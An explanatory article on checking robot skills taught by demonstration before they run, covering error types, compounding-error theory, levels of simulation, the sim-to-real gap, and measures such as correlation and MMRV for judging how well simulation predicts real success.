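# Checking a taught robot skill before it runs: simulation, visualisation in the workspace, and the limits of each

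## Why check a taught robot skill before it runs, and what can be wrong with it?

Learning from demonstration, also called programming by demonstration or imitation learning, is a way of teaching a robot by showing it a task instead of programming it. A person performs the task, usually several times, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a skill that the robot can run on its own. The method's appeal is that the teacher needs to understand the task but not the robot, so someone who has never written code can still teach a robot to pack crates.

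Any handful of demonstrations fits many different skills, and people usually find out which one the robot has learned by switching it on and watching. Two methods may show this before the robot moves. An engineer can run the skill in a simulated copy of the workspace, or an operator can wear an augmented-reality headset that shows the planned motion over the real table and obstacles. How much either method can reveal depends on the form of the skill and the kind of mistake in it.

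### From demonstration to skill

*ARC-LfD*, a paper by Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues on an augmented-reality system for inspecting and editing taught skills, distinguishes three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it through the task while sensors in the joints record the motion. In teleoperation, the teacher drives the robot from a distance with a joystick or hand controller. In passive observation, the teacher does the task while motion-tracking equipment records it, and software then has to translate the human's movements into those of a machine with different joints and a different reach.

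How a person demonstrates a skill can introduce faults into it. Luebbers and colleagues cite earlier work in which kinesthetic teaching generally produced more successful skills than teleoperation and users preferred it. They also cite a study of people who guided an arm close to its singularities, postures in which it loses the ability to move in some direction. The resulting skills performed poorly, and a beginner has no reason to know which postures to avoid.

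The algorithm turns the recordings into a skill in one of three forms. For the first, a keyframe skill, it stretches and compresses the demonstrations in time so that matching moments line up. It then groups the aligned points into successive clusters and fits a probability distribution to each. Each distribution is a keyframe, a region through which the robot must pass. To run the skill, the robot draws one waypoint at random from each keyframe, and a motion planner fills in the path between them. Two runs of the same skill can therefore follow different paths. Keyframe skills are coarse but compact. Luebbers and colleagues built each of their test skills from eight kinesthetic demonstrations.

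A trajectory model stores the shape of the whole movement. One common kind, the dynamic movement primitive, is a set of equations that generates the path as the arm moves, pulling the arm towards a goal while preserving the demonstrated curve. If the goal moves, the curve stretches to reach it. Some trajectory models have a mathematical proof that the motion will end at the goal, but the goal may still be wrong, and the arm may hit something as it follows the stretched curve.

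A neural policy is a learned function from what the robot senses to what it does next, and it contains no stored path. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which splits the demonstrations into pairs of observation and action and trains a network to predict the action from the observation. Most current policies predict a short sequence of the next k actions from one observation, called an action chunk. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies use chunking in some form. The robot executes all or some of the chunk without checking its sensors again, then takes a new observation and computes the next chunk.

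This difference in form affects what can be checked before the robot moves. Software can lay out a keyframe skill from start to finish in advance. But a neural policy's next action depends on the current camera image, which depends on everything the arm has done so far, so there is no complete path to inspect until the policy has run, either in the real world or in simulation.

### The case for checking first

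OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists unpredicted movement among the causes of contact injuries in its technical manual on industrial robots. OSHA warns there that a person teaching a robot can be inside the space where the arm moves, and that a mistake can injure them. It also describes robot movement as predictable while the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, but says any change to either can affect the motion. An older OSHA guideline cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection and repair rather than in normal operation. The first run of a newly taught skill is such a test, and the teacher may still be within reach of the arm.

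The accident statistics do not show how many injuries come from wrongly taught motion. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which a robot injured an operator. In 191 of them, the machinery trapped or crushed part of the body. Another 134 were collisions, most of which involved a worker who came too close or a robot that started up suddenly. About 11% of the accidents happened during installation or preparation. The paper sorts the direct causes under headings such as access to dangerous places, maloperation and troubleshooting, and none of these headings isolates a skill that a robot had learned wrongly. The figures are good evidence that sudden motion near people is dangerous, but they do not give an accident rate for taught skills.

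Even a lightweight robot can do harm. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center drove a lightweight arm into test materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin, in some trials with sharp tools such as a screwdriver or a knife. With collision detection switched off, the robot penetrated soft tissue deeply. The collisions were deliberate and controlled, so they show how bad an accident can be but not how often one happens.

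Most faulty skills will presumably break something or waste material rather than hurt anyone. In one task, Luebbers and colleagues had their robot lower a rectangular object into a crate of nearly the same size. An arm that had learned the wrong orientation would have driven the object against the crate. A pouring robot with a comparable fault would empty its cup onto the table. In both cases, the teacher would learn of the mistake from the damage or waste it caused.

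Teachers usually cannot find these faults by reading the skill itself. In *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning*, Diehl, Plopski and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that people find it difficult to judge, before execution, whether a robot has learned its task correctly, and they argue that this lowers trust in the robot. A keyframe skill is essentially a list of probability distributions over arm postures, and few people can tell from six joint angles that an elbow is heading for a shelf. A neural policy is harder still to read, since it consists of numerical weights, and even its designers cannot tell what the arm will do just by reading them.

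### Four kinds of error

Even a simple task, such as a robot carrying a full cup across a table and pouring it into a bowl, can go wrong in at least four ways.

Suppose the teacher gives eight demonstrations and keeps the cup upright in every one because it is full. The recordings contain only arm positions. They do not record the liquid, or show that keeping the cup upright is a requirement while the teacher's slight swing to the left is a habit. A motion planner joining two waypoints may therefore tip the cup. This is an intent error, meaning that the robot has learned a different task from the one the teacher meant. A ninth upright demonstration would add little, because arm positions do not contain the missing information. Luebbers and colleagues make the same point about cup-carrying. In the learning method they build on, the teacher states the missing condition, called a constraint,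 aloud while demonstrating (for example, that the cup must stay upright until it is over the bowl), and the algorithm rejects candidate waypoints that break it.

Even if the robot has learned exactly what the teacher meant, its motion can end in a collision if somebody later leaves a box in the middle of the table. This is a workspace error, meaning that the motion is wrong for the objects and obstacles now present. Luebbers and colleagues staged one by teaching a robot to move objects across an empty table and then stacking foam blocks halfway across. None of the eight demonstrations had required the arm to rise at that point. The user repaired the skill without a new demonstration by adding a height constraint that lifted the arm over the stack.

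A motion can also look correct but fail because of force, friction, slip or deformation. These failures are called contact errors. For example, the arm may follow the right path around the box and keep the cup level, but the cup slides out of the gripper halfway across because the outside is wet. The cup may also be fuller than the ones in the demonstrations and too heavy for the grip, or made of thin plastic that buckles. Recorded arm positions are a poor guide to contact errors because the same positions can occur with a firm hold or a failing one. These errors can be dangerous. OSHA lists released parts and gripper failures among the sources of injury from flying objects.

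Finally, the bowl may be somewhere new. If every demonstration had the bowl at the front of the table and today it is at the back, a skill that replays its waypoints will pour onto the table. A neural policy will receive a camera image unlike anything in its training data, and its output may or may not be sensible. This is a coverage error, meaning that the skill fails in situations the demonstrations did not include. Luebbers and colleagues also tested a moved bowl, and got the robot to pour in the right place by having the user mark the new position with a constraint. They note that this requires the original demonstrations to have varied enough. An edit can select among the motions a skill already contains, and there are fewer to choose from if all eight demonstrations were nearly identical.

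These categories overlap. The collision could also be called a coverage error, since no demonstration included the box either. It is more useful to separate the categories by what it takes to find the fault. Comparing one planned motion with the current scene is enough to find a workspace error. Coverage depends on how the skill performs across many scenes, including ones nobody has set up yet, so a skill that looks perfect in the current scene can still fail in a later one.

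### How small errors compound

Even if nobody moves the bowl, a robot's own errors can also lead it into a situation that no demonstration included, a problem called compounding error. Suppose a neural policy steers the cup slightly too far to the left. The next camera image then differs a little from any in the demonstrations, so the next prediction is likely to be a little worse, which takes the cup further off course.

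Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad it can get. Their result is easiest to follow in the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost something between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as a step can be. Let ε be the average rate at which the learned policy π picks a different action from the expert's policy π*, measured on the situations that the expert's own runs pass through. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

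J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 0.001 × 100² = 10, where a run that is bad at every step costs 100. If the extra cost grew only linearly with T, it would be εT = 0.1.

The factor of a hundred arises because one early mistake can affect every later step. If all of the policy's mistakes fall on the first step, one run in ten goes wrong at once, never recovers, and incurs the full cost at all 100 steps. Averaged over the steps of the expert's runs, the error rate is still only 0.001, but the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run and the policy can't recover from any of them, the figure is about 5. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems a policy does this badly.

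If the learner can recover from mistakes, so that a single wrong action never adds more than u to the cost of the rest of the run, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. However, ε must now be the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. To lower that rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the current policy runs, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data set. They tried it on two video games, where a crash does no damage. On a physical arm, the same procedure would have a half-trained policy moving real cups, which a check beforehand is supposed to avoid.

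*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the performance gap between learner and expert can grow only linearly with the length of the task. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. Their result holds if the expert is deterministic, the candidate policies include the expert's own, and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot, longer tasks did not widen the gap once they had normalised the reward for length.

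That result is more helpful for programs that choose among discrete moves than for robot arms. An arm's commands are continuous quantities such as positions and angles, and a network will almost never match the expert's values exactly. If every small deviation counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and a bound of εT² is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that small deviations can lead to large errors even when disturbances to the system die away by themselves. The error of a smooth, deterministic imitator during execution can then exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Their proof uses two possible systems that the learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations alone. Any policy that imitates the expert closely makes one of the two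 unstable, so small errors grow into large ones in that system.

Robot policies work far better in practice than this would suggest, and chunking seems to be part of the reason. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth in error if the system is stable while it executes a fixed sequence of commands. They argue that arms taking position commands for the hand generally meet this condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the hand back to its target. For systems that lack this stability, they showed that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations can prevent the growth, since the recordings then include small departures and the expert's corrections. Researchers still dispute why chunking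 helps in real use. On a suite of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy which chose one action at a time, from an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. They attribute part of chunking's benefit in other settings to an effect like averaging over several models.

So the figure of 10 illustrates how errors can compound, but it is a poor forecast for any particular arm. The refinements do not change the practical lesson that a neural policy that predicts the teacher's actions almost perfectly on recorded demonstrations may still fail when its own actions determine what it observes next. Lazzati and colleagues compute prediction error to analyse their policies, but explicitly do not treat it as a proxy for task success. Evidence of success has to come from rollouts, which are complete runs of the skill, real or simulated. Keyframe skills largely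 avoid compounding errors because the planner fixes the path between waypoints instead of choosing each small movement from a new camera image. But the replayed path does not adjust if the bowl moves.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a robot has learned its task correctly may be asking whether the skill is what the teacher meant, whether it is safe here, with these objects on the table and these people around the robot, or whether it will succeed.

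The answers to these questions can easily differ. A robot that carries the cup upright around the box and then drops it has done what the teacher meant and hurt nobody, but it has failed the task. A robot that tips out cold water over an empty table may be safe enough, but it is doing the wrong task. An arm that repeats the demonstration perfectly may swing through the place where a colleague has just leaned in.

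Intent, safety and success also call for different evidence. Only the teacher can say what the skill was meant to do, because the recordings leave part of it out. Safety depends on distances, speeds, forces and where people are standing, and software can compute much of that without information about what the cup is for. Success is a rate, so estimating it takes repeated runs. A skill that fails at random in one run out of twenty has a 95% chance of passing a single trial and about a 60% chance of passing ten in a row. An operator therefore learns very little from one clean preview about how often the skill will deliver the cup.

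## How does a simulator test a taught skill, and what must its model contain?

A simulator is a program that computes what a robot would do in a model of its workspace. An engineer can run a skill there hundreds of times, with a bowl in a different place each time, and a simulated spill does no damage. The result is only as reliable as the model, and models differ greatly in what they contain. The simplest simulation just moves a drawing of the arm. A second level adds mass, friction and contact, and a third also produces camera images so that a neural policy can react to them.

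### Kinematic replay

Kinematic replay moves a drawn robot along the planned path, often in RViz, the standard 3D viewer for the Robot Operating System (ROS). The main input is a robot description, a file that gives the shape of each link of the arm and each joint's axis and range of rotation. At each point on the path, the software uses the joint angles to calculate where every link must be, then draws the arm there. If the engineer also enters the shapes and positions of the objects on the table, a planning program can test at each point whether the arm overlaps any of them. Without that test, the drawn arm will pass through a drawn box, because replay includes no forces.

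This is enough to find many workspace errors, provided the box is in the model. It can also expose an intent error. If the engineer has attached a cup to the drawn gripper, a teacher who sees the cup tip halfway across the table will recognise the mistake. Software can detect the tilt too, if somebody has specified that the cup must stay upright. Contact errors don't show up because nothing in the drawing can slip or bend.

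What an engineer can replay depends on the form of the skill. A keyframe skill samples new waypoints for each run, so a replay matches the real run only if the robot executes the same stored path. Otherwise the engineer must replay many samples. With a trajectory model, the engineer can move the bowl and see whether the curve still reaches it without hitting anything, which exposes some coverage errors. With a neural policy, the viewer can only play back movements the policy has already computed, because kinematic replay supplies no camera images.

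### Physics simulation

A physics simulator such as Gazebo or MuJoCo calculates how the arm and the objects push on each other. It advances in time steps, often of a few milliseconds, so a ten-second carry takes 5,000 steps at 2 milliseconds each. In each step it calculates the torque that the motors apply to bring the arm towards its commanded position, finds which surfaces are touching, calculates the contact and friction forces between them, and updates every speed and position.

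Besides what replay needs, the engineer must supply each object's mass and how it is distributed, the friction between surfaces, the stiffness of anything that deforms, and the behaviour of the motors and their controller. A simulator can then expose contact errors, but only if these values are right. Suppose two gripper fingers each press on a 0.4 kg cup with a force of 10 newtons. The cup weighs about 3.9 newtons, and friction can hold up to 2 × 10 × μ newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient between finger and cup. Friction can hold 6 newtons if the cup is dry and μ = 0.3, but only 3 newtons if it is wet and μ = 0.15, so the wet cup slides out. If the engineer entered the dry value, the simulated robot will deliver the cup every time, and repeating the simulation will not show that a wet cup would slip.

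Contact calculations are also slow, so engineers model shapes in detail only where the task needs it. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a set of test tasks that depend heavily on contact, uses detailed surface geometry for screw threads and insertion passages and simpler shapes elsewhere. It models each printed spring as a simple spring and damper, which reproduces the resistance the gripper meets without simulating how the whole spring deforms.

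### Closed-loop simulation

A simulator for a neural policy must also simulate a camera. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator as two functions. The dynamics model, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), computes the next state of the scene from its state sₜ and the robot's action aₜ at time t. The appearance model, oₜ = g(sₜ), turns a state into the observation oₜ that the policy receives, such as a camera image. The simulator renders an image, the policy computes a chunk of actions from it, the physics engine carries them out, and the simulator renders the resulting scene.

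The extra inputs are the position and lens properties of each camera, the lighting, and the colour and texture of every visible surface. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated tasks with real ones, takes its camera parameters from videos of the real scene and its sizes and masses from physical measurements. It uses estimates for properties that could not be measured, such as the elasticity of a jelly.

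Of the three levels, only this one can show a neural policy's errors compounding. It is also the best level for finding that policy's coverage errors, because the engineer can vary the scene far beyond the demonstrations. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks built for this purpose. One policy put a cup on a plate in 90% of runs under conditions like those of its training data. The same policy never succeeded when the benchmark varied conditions such as lighting, objects, table height and camera settings.

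Somebody still has to write the rule that decides whether a run has succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the example of a rule that accepts an insertion because the part reached the right depth, even though the insertion would not hold in a real fixture. A rule can hide an intent error in the same way. If it checks only that the cup ended up over the bowl, it will pass a robot that tipped the cup on the way.

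### Fidelity depends on the error

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real workspace in the respects that decide the outcome, which depend on the error the engineer is looking for. To check whether the robot's elbow will hit a shelf, the engineer needs a model with accurate shapes and positions, but the shelf's colour is irrelevant. But colour can matter a great deal to a neural policy. When Zhang and colleagues left out a colour-correction step, a policy that pushes a T-shaped block across a table pushed it differently. In another of their tasks, the robot had to thread a rope through a clip, and it failed when the simulated rope had the wrong stiffness.

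Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the difference between the two environments from the difference in a policy's results. They call the second the performance gap:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected reward that policy π earns in each environment. They argue that an exact copy of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy that is robust to the differences can do equally well in both. That is reassuring for someone who trains a policy in simulation and wants it to work on a real arm. A check has to meet a further condition, since it must also give the right answer for policies that are not robust. A crude simulator may have a small performance gap for a good policy and a large one for a faulty policy.

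Still, a crude simulator can find real faults. For *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), Cui, Rayyan and colleagues built EgoGym, a MuJoCo simulator that gives up realistic images for speed and variety. Its picking task draws on 915 objects, and they ran 5,000 simulated attempts for each version of the policy they analysed. Even without realistic images, they could see that the gripper in one version often took hold of the object but did not lift it far enough. They traced this to the demonstrations, which contained many moments just after the grasp when the hand barely moved, and they removed those moments before training the next version.

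Some tasks are hard even for a specialised physics engine. *CRISP* (2026) compares its own simulator with MuJoCo and Isaac Sim on inserting a peg into a very tight hole. None of the three completely prevents simulated solids from sinking into each other, and Isaac Sim sometimes failed at the tightest tolerance, 50 micrometres. Flaws on that scale would hardly matter for a robot lowering an object into a crate with a centimetre to spare, and errors in the crate's position would matter far more.

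### A worked example: 10 mm of clearance

Take the crate task of Luebbers and colleagues and suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the object has 10 mm to spare on each side. In simulation it goes in cleanly, because the model puts everything exactly where the engineer entered it. On the real table, the crate's position may differ from the model with a standard deviation of 5 mm. Imperfect calibration of the robot adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the object sits slightly differently in the gripper each time, with a standard deviation of 6 mm. If these errors are independent, their squares add:

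σ = √(5² + 2² + 6²) = √65 ≈ 8.1 mm.

The object hits the crate if the combined error along one horizontal axis exceeds 10 mm either way, which is 1.24 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a skill that runs cleanly in simulation will still fail in about 21% of runs. If the other horizontal axis has the same clearance and the same distribution of errors, about 38% of runs will fail.

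A better physics engine or more realistic lighting would not change these figures. Perfect calibration of the robot would lower the failure rate only from 21% to 20%, while halving the variation in the grip would lower it to about 10%. With 30 mm to spare instead of 10 mm, the original errors would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 runs, and the same simple model would be adequate.

The simulator can reveal the problem if the engineer includes the errors in the test. Before each run, a program can shift the crate, the arm and the held object by random amounts with these standard deviations, and about 215 runs in 1,000 will then fail. But someone first has to measure how far the real crate, arm and object stray. If the engineer guesses 1 mm for each, the skill will look safe in simulation again.

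### The sim-to-real gap

Researchers call the difference between a simulated and a real environment the reality gap or sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues divide its causes among dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Most simulators treat arms and objects as perfectly rigid, although real links bend under load and real joints have some play. Friction is hard to measure and can change as parts wear. Simulators also divide time into steps, which introduces small errors that can build up over a long task. Real sensors measure object positions and joint angles with some error, but *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on force-based grasping, notes that simulations often supply exact values.

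Contact is especially hard to simulate because surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators simplify contact to keep the calculation fast, for example by modelling it at single points or as imaginary springs between surfaces. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that these simplifications can produce unstable grasps and forces that would not exist in reality.

Different physics engines can give different results for whether a robot drops an object. *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a new simulator, includes a test in which a simulated arm grips a cube, a ball or a bottle and shakes it hard. The arm kept its grip in all 90 trials in the new simulator, and in 60 out of 90 in both Isaac Sim and another simulator, Genesis. It often dropped the object in several MuJoCo configurations. The test compared the engines with one another, not with a real gripper. A perfect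 score is evidence of a stable calculation, but a real gripper might have dropped some of the objects too. An engineer who checks a carrying skill in only one engine could get a pass or a failure that reflects the choice of software.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, finds that most published explanations of the gap between simulation and reality are not based on measurements of its cause. Where researchers have identified a cause, it has usually been perception or actuation rather than contact. In one project, objects overlapped when researchers replayed real recordings in simulation. The overlap came from errors in the object positions that the tracking system had recorded, not from a bad contact model.

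*Physical AI* recommends testing the dynamics directly by sending the same commands to the simulated and the real robot and comparing their responses. X Square Robot used this approach to tune two controller settings, which determine how hard each joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it damps the movement. An optimisation program tried different values until the simulated hand followed recorded motions to within millimetres. Because the recordings came from teleoperation, this kind of calibration does not require anyone to run an untested skill. X Square Robot cautions that the settings that best reproduce recorded motion may not be the best for handling objects, because contact adds loads to the arm.

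Even after this calibration, a neural policy trained only on real demonstrations behaved differently in the simulator. It put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The behaviour differed more than these rates suggest, because the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated one typically needed several attempts, and took ten in the run X Square Robot describes. The policy placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real runs and in none of the simulated ones. A failed attempt in simulation could fold the legs, leaving the glasses in a position that the policy had not met in training and could not recover from. X Square Robot attributes the gap to the simulator, the controller or the rendering, without establishing which.

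A check based on this simulator would have rejected a skill that usually works. The spoon task shows that similar success rates can come from very different behaviour, so someone who wants to know whether the robot will knock a glass off the table needs to watch the simulated runs as well as count the successes.

### Building the model

The oldest way to build a simulated workspace is by hand. An engineer selects a model of the robot, finds or draws the objects, arranges them and chooses how to represent their physics. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) presents a tool that speeds this up. The user runs the task, compares the simulated motion with the real one and adjusts the contact and material settings until the two "qualitatively agree". This procedure produced 18 simulations, some with cables, cloth and soft objects. However, the user judges the match by eye, and settings that reproduce one slow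 movement may be wrong for a faster one.

Scanning an object saves much of the work of drawing its shape. A phone or depth camera records the object from several sides, and software joins the views into a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. A mesh is only a shell, so the physics engine also needs a solid shape, a mass and a friction value. X Square Robot's pipeline for preparing objects first tries to represent the solid shape with simple forms such as boxes and spheres, and uses several pieces when an object's hollows matter. It estimates mass from volume and assigns friction based on the object's apparent material. These defaults are sensible for a wooden block but risky for an opaque cup, which has the same outer shape and looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty.

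Gaussian splatting produces far more realistic images. It rebuilds a scene from photographs or video as a cloud of soft-edged, coloured blobs. An optimisation program adjusts each blob's position, size, colour and transparency until pictures of the cloud match the photographs. The computer can then draw the scene from viewpoints that nobody photographed, which is useful when the robot has a camera on its wrist. But the blobs have no mass and cannot collide with anything, so a separate physics model has to move them.

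Zhang and colleagues built such a combination for soft objects. They scanned the robot and its table with an iPhone, scanned each object separately, and divided the result into robot, objects and background in an interactive editor. Software then lined up the scanned arm with its robot description and assigned each blob to the nearest link, so the picture of the arm could move. They also corrected the colours, because a phone and a robot's camera record them differently. For the physics, they filmed a person handling each object and modelled the object as many small masses joined by springs. An optimisation program adjusted the springs until the simulated object moved as the real one had in the video. During a run, the masses and springs move first and carry the blobs with them.

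This approach can model objects that a more conventional simulator handles poorly. Zhang and colleagues could not get a plush toy to behave stably in IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator, and had to model a rope there as a chain of rigid links. Their own simulator worked for both, and its success rates largely rose and fell with the real ones. They attribute the remaining differences to mismatches in appearance and dynamics and to the small number of runs. Each set of springs comes from a single video of someone handling the object. If the robot squeezes the toy much harder than the person did, the video offers little evidence of how the toy will respond.

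A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera image from recent images and robot actions, without a separate physics engine. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained one for each of several tasks. For each real task, they recorded about 600 episodes of a robot interacting with the objects, which took one person around six hours. Training took about 18 more hours on a high-end graphics processor. The model runs at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card, and a neural policy can act in it much as it would in front of a real camera.

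A world model predicts each image partly from its own earlier predictions, so its errors also compound. In comparisons over 19 seconds of simulated time, the robot drifted out of position or small details disappeared in older models. Wang and colleagues reduced these errors by adding a little noise to the past images during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect inputs. Their model stayed stable for more than ten minutes. However, their images were only 128 × 128 pixels, and they restricted the robot's movements in some tasks. A thin cable or a few millimetres of clearance could easily disappear at that resolution.

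On three of the four comparison tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the world model than in reality. For a safety check, this is more dangerous than scoring too low, because it makes a faulty skill look better than it is. The tests also started from arrangements like those in the training recordings. If someone puts a new box in the middle of the table, the recordings may not show what happens when the arm hits it, but the predicted images could still look convincing. The images also don't directly give the distances and forces that a safety check needs.

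### Is building the model worth the trouble?

Luebbers and colleagues object that checking a skill in simulation requires a high-fidelity model of the environment, and that obtaining one "may be a technical endeavor". They also note that even a small change in the workspace may require an entirely new set of demonstrations. The same change can make the model outdated, so the work of building it may have to be repeated.

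The objection is weakest for simple collision checks, where a few boxes sized with a tape measure can be enough to show that an arm will hit a shelf. Phone scanning has also made realistic images much easier to produce, and Zhang and colleagues needed to scan the scene only once per task. However, someone must still separate the scan into parts, fit the springs and write a rule for success. These are engineering jobs, and a teacher who cannot program is unlikely to be able to do them.

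A model goes stale when the scene changes, and the work needed to update it depends on what changed. If the bowl moves, the engineer can type in its new position. X Square Robot describes scenes through relations, such as one object standing to the left of another on a particular surface, so that software can work out a valid new layout when someone changes the table or swaps an object. A new rigid box needs a scan or a few measurements, and a new soft object needs another video. A world model would probably need new recordings of the robot interacting with whatever has changed. That could take hours, and the operator wants to finish the check before the next run.

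All of these updates depend on somebody noticing the change. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues could overlay the simulated scene on a live camera picture and arrange the real objects to match it. On a working table, the model must instead be updated to match the objects actually there. If a colleague leaves a box in the robot's path after the scan, the simulated arm will meet no obstacle and the check will pass. An overlay on the real workspace at least keeps the box in the operator's view.

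## How well does simulation predict what the real robot will do?

Researchers test a simulator's predictions by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. They usually include several policies, because testing only one can't show whether the simulator separates good policies from bad ones. The results are encouraging for a developer choosing between policies, but much less helpful to an operator who wants to know whether a particular skill will work on a particular table.

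### Correlation and rank violations

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ its success rate in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all N policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)²].

The correlation equals 1 if the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 if there is no linear relation. The two rates need not be equal. If a simulator halves every policy's success rate, the correlation is still exactly 1.

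A developer choosing between policies mainly needs the simulator to put them in the right order. SIMPLER, a 2024 project that built simulated versions of real robot tests, introduced a measure for this called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies, let V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator gets their order wrong, and 0 if it gets it right. Then

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

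For each policy, the formula takes the worst ordering mistake involving that policy, measured by the gap in real success, and then averages these gaps over all the policies. A perfect score is zero. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good adds little to the score.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 30% of real runs, and in 50%, 55% and 20% of simulated ones. The correlation is high, at about 0.86. The simulator misorders only the first two policies, whose real success rates differ by 0.2, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13. Yet a developer who trusts this simulator will choose the second policy, whose success rate on the real robot is 20 percentage points lower than the first's. The simulator also understates the best policy's success rate by 30 percentage points, and neither measure shows this directly.

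MMRV can also make a simulator that is too hard look better than it is. If all three policies fail every simulated run, they tie at zero. The formula counts each tie as an error only for the policy that is worse on the real robot, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.23. A simulator that reversed the order would score 0.43. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they modelled rope threading in IsaacLab. The correlation was only 0.24, but the MMRV was a moderate 0.27 because the policies consistently did badly in the simulator.

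### What the paired tests found

Zhang and colleagues used their own Gaussian-splatting simulator to test four types of neural policy on packing a plush toy into a small box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block. They trained the policies only on real demonstrations, between 39 and 60 per task, and saved versions (checkpoints) at several stages of training. Each checkpoint ran from the same starting arrangements in simulation and on the real robot, with 20 arrangements for the toy, 27 for the rope and 16 for the block. The correlations between simulated and real results were 0.94, 0.90 and 0.92 respectively, and the MMRV values were 0.08, 0.17 and 0.11.

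They also degraded the simulator to see which parts of it mattered. Without colour correction, the correlation for block pushing fell to 0.53, but giving the block the wrong friction hardly changed the correlation. For the toy, the larger loss came from the physics, with the correlation falling to 0.69 when every simulated spring had the same stiffness.

These are good results, but the samples are small. A policy that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulated tests with 200 random starting arrangements per checkpoint, and the lowest correlation they found was 0.90. The additional simulated tests make the simulated rates much more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the real rates.

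The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. A high correlation is easier to get when their performance differs widely, as it often does between checkpoints from early and late in training. One of the toy-packing policies peaked after 5,000 training steps and was much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. A simulator that detects a change that large is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it might still misrank five good policies whose real success rates all lay between 85% and 92%.

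*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes with standard tasks for testing policies. For picking up objects, it compares simulated scores with 752 real attempts from RoboArena, a project that distributes the testing of policies on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, and the Spearman correlation, which uses the policies' ranks instead of their success rates, was 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing drawers, cupboards and similar fixtures were also positive, but they were based on fewer real attempts and were less certain.

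The simulated picking tasks took place in generated houses, not copies of the real robots' workspaces. The scoring also differed, as a simulated attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the object by a centimetre, while the real scores gave credit for partial success. The result is therefore good evidence that a policy that is generally better at picking in MolmoSpaces is also better in reality, but it does not predict how often a robot will succeed at picking up a particular cup from a particular table.

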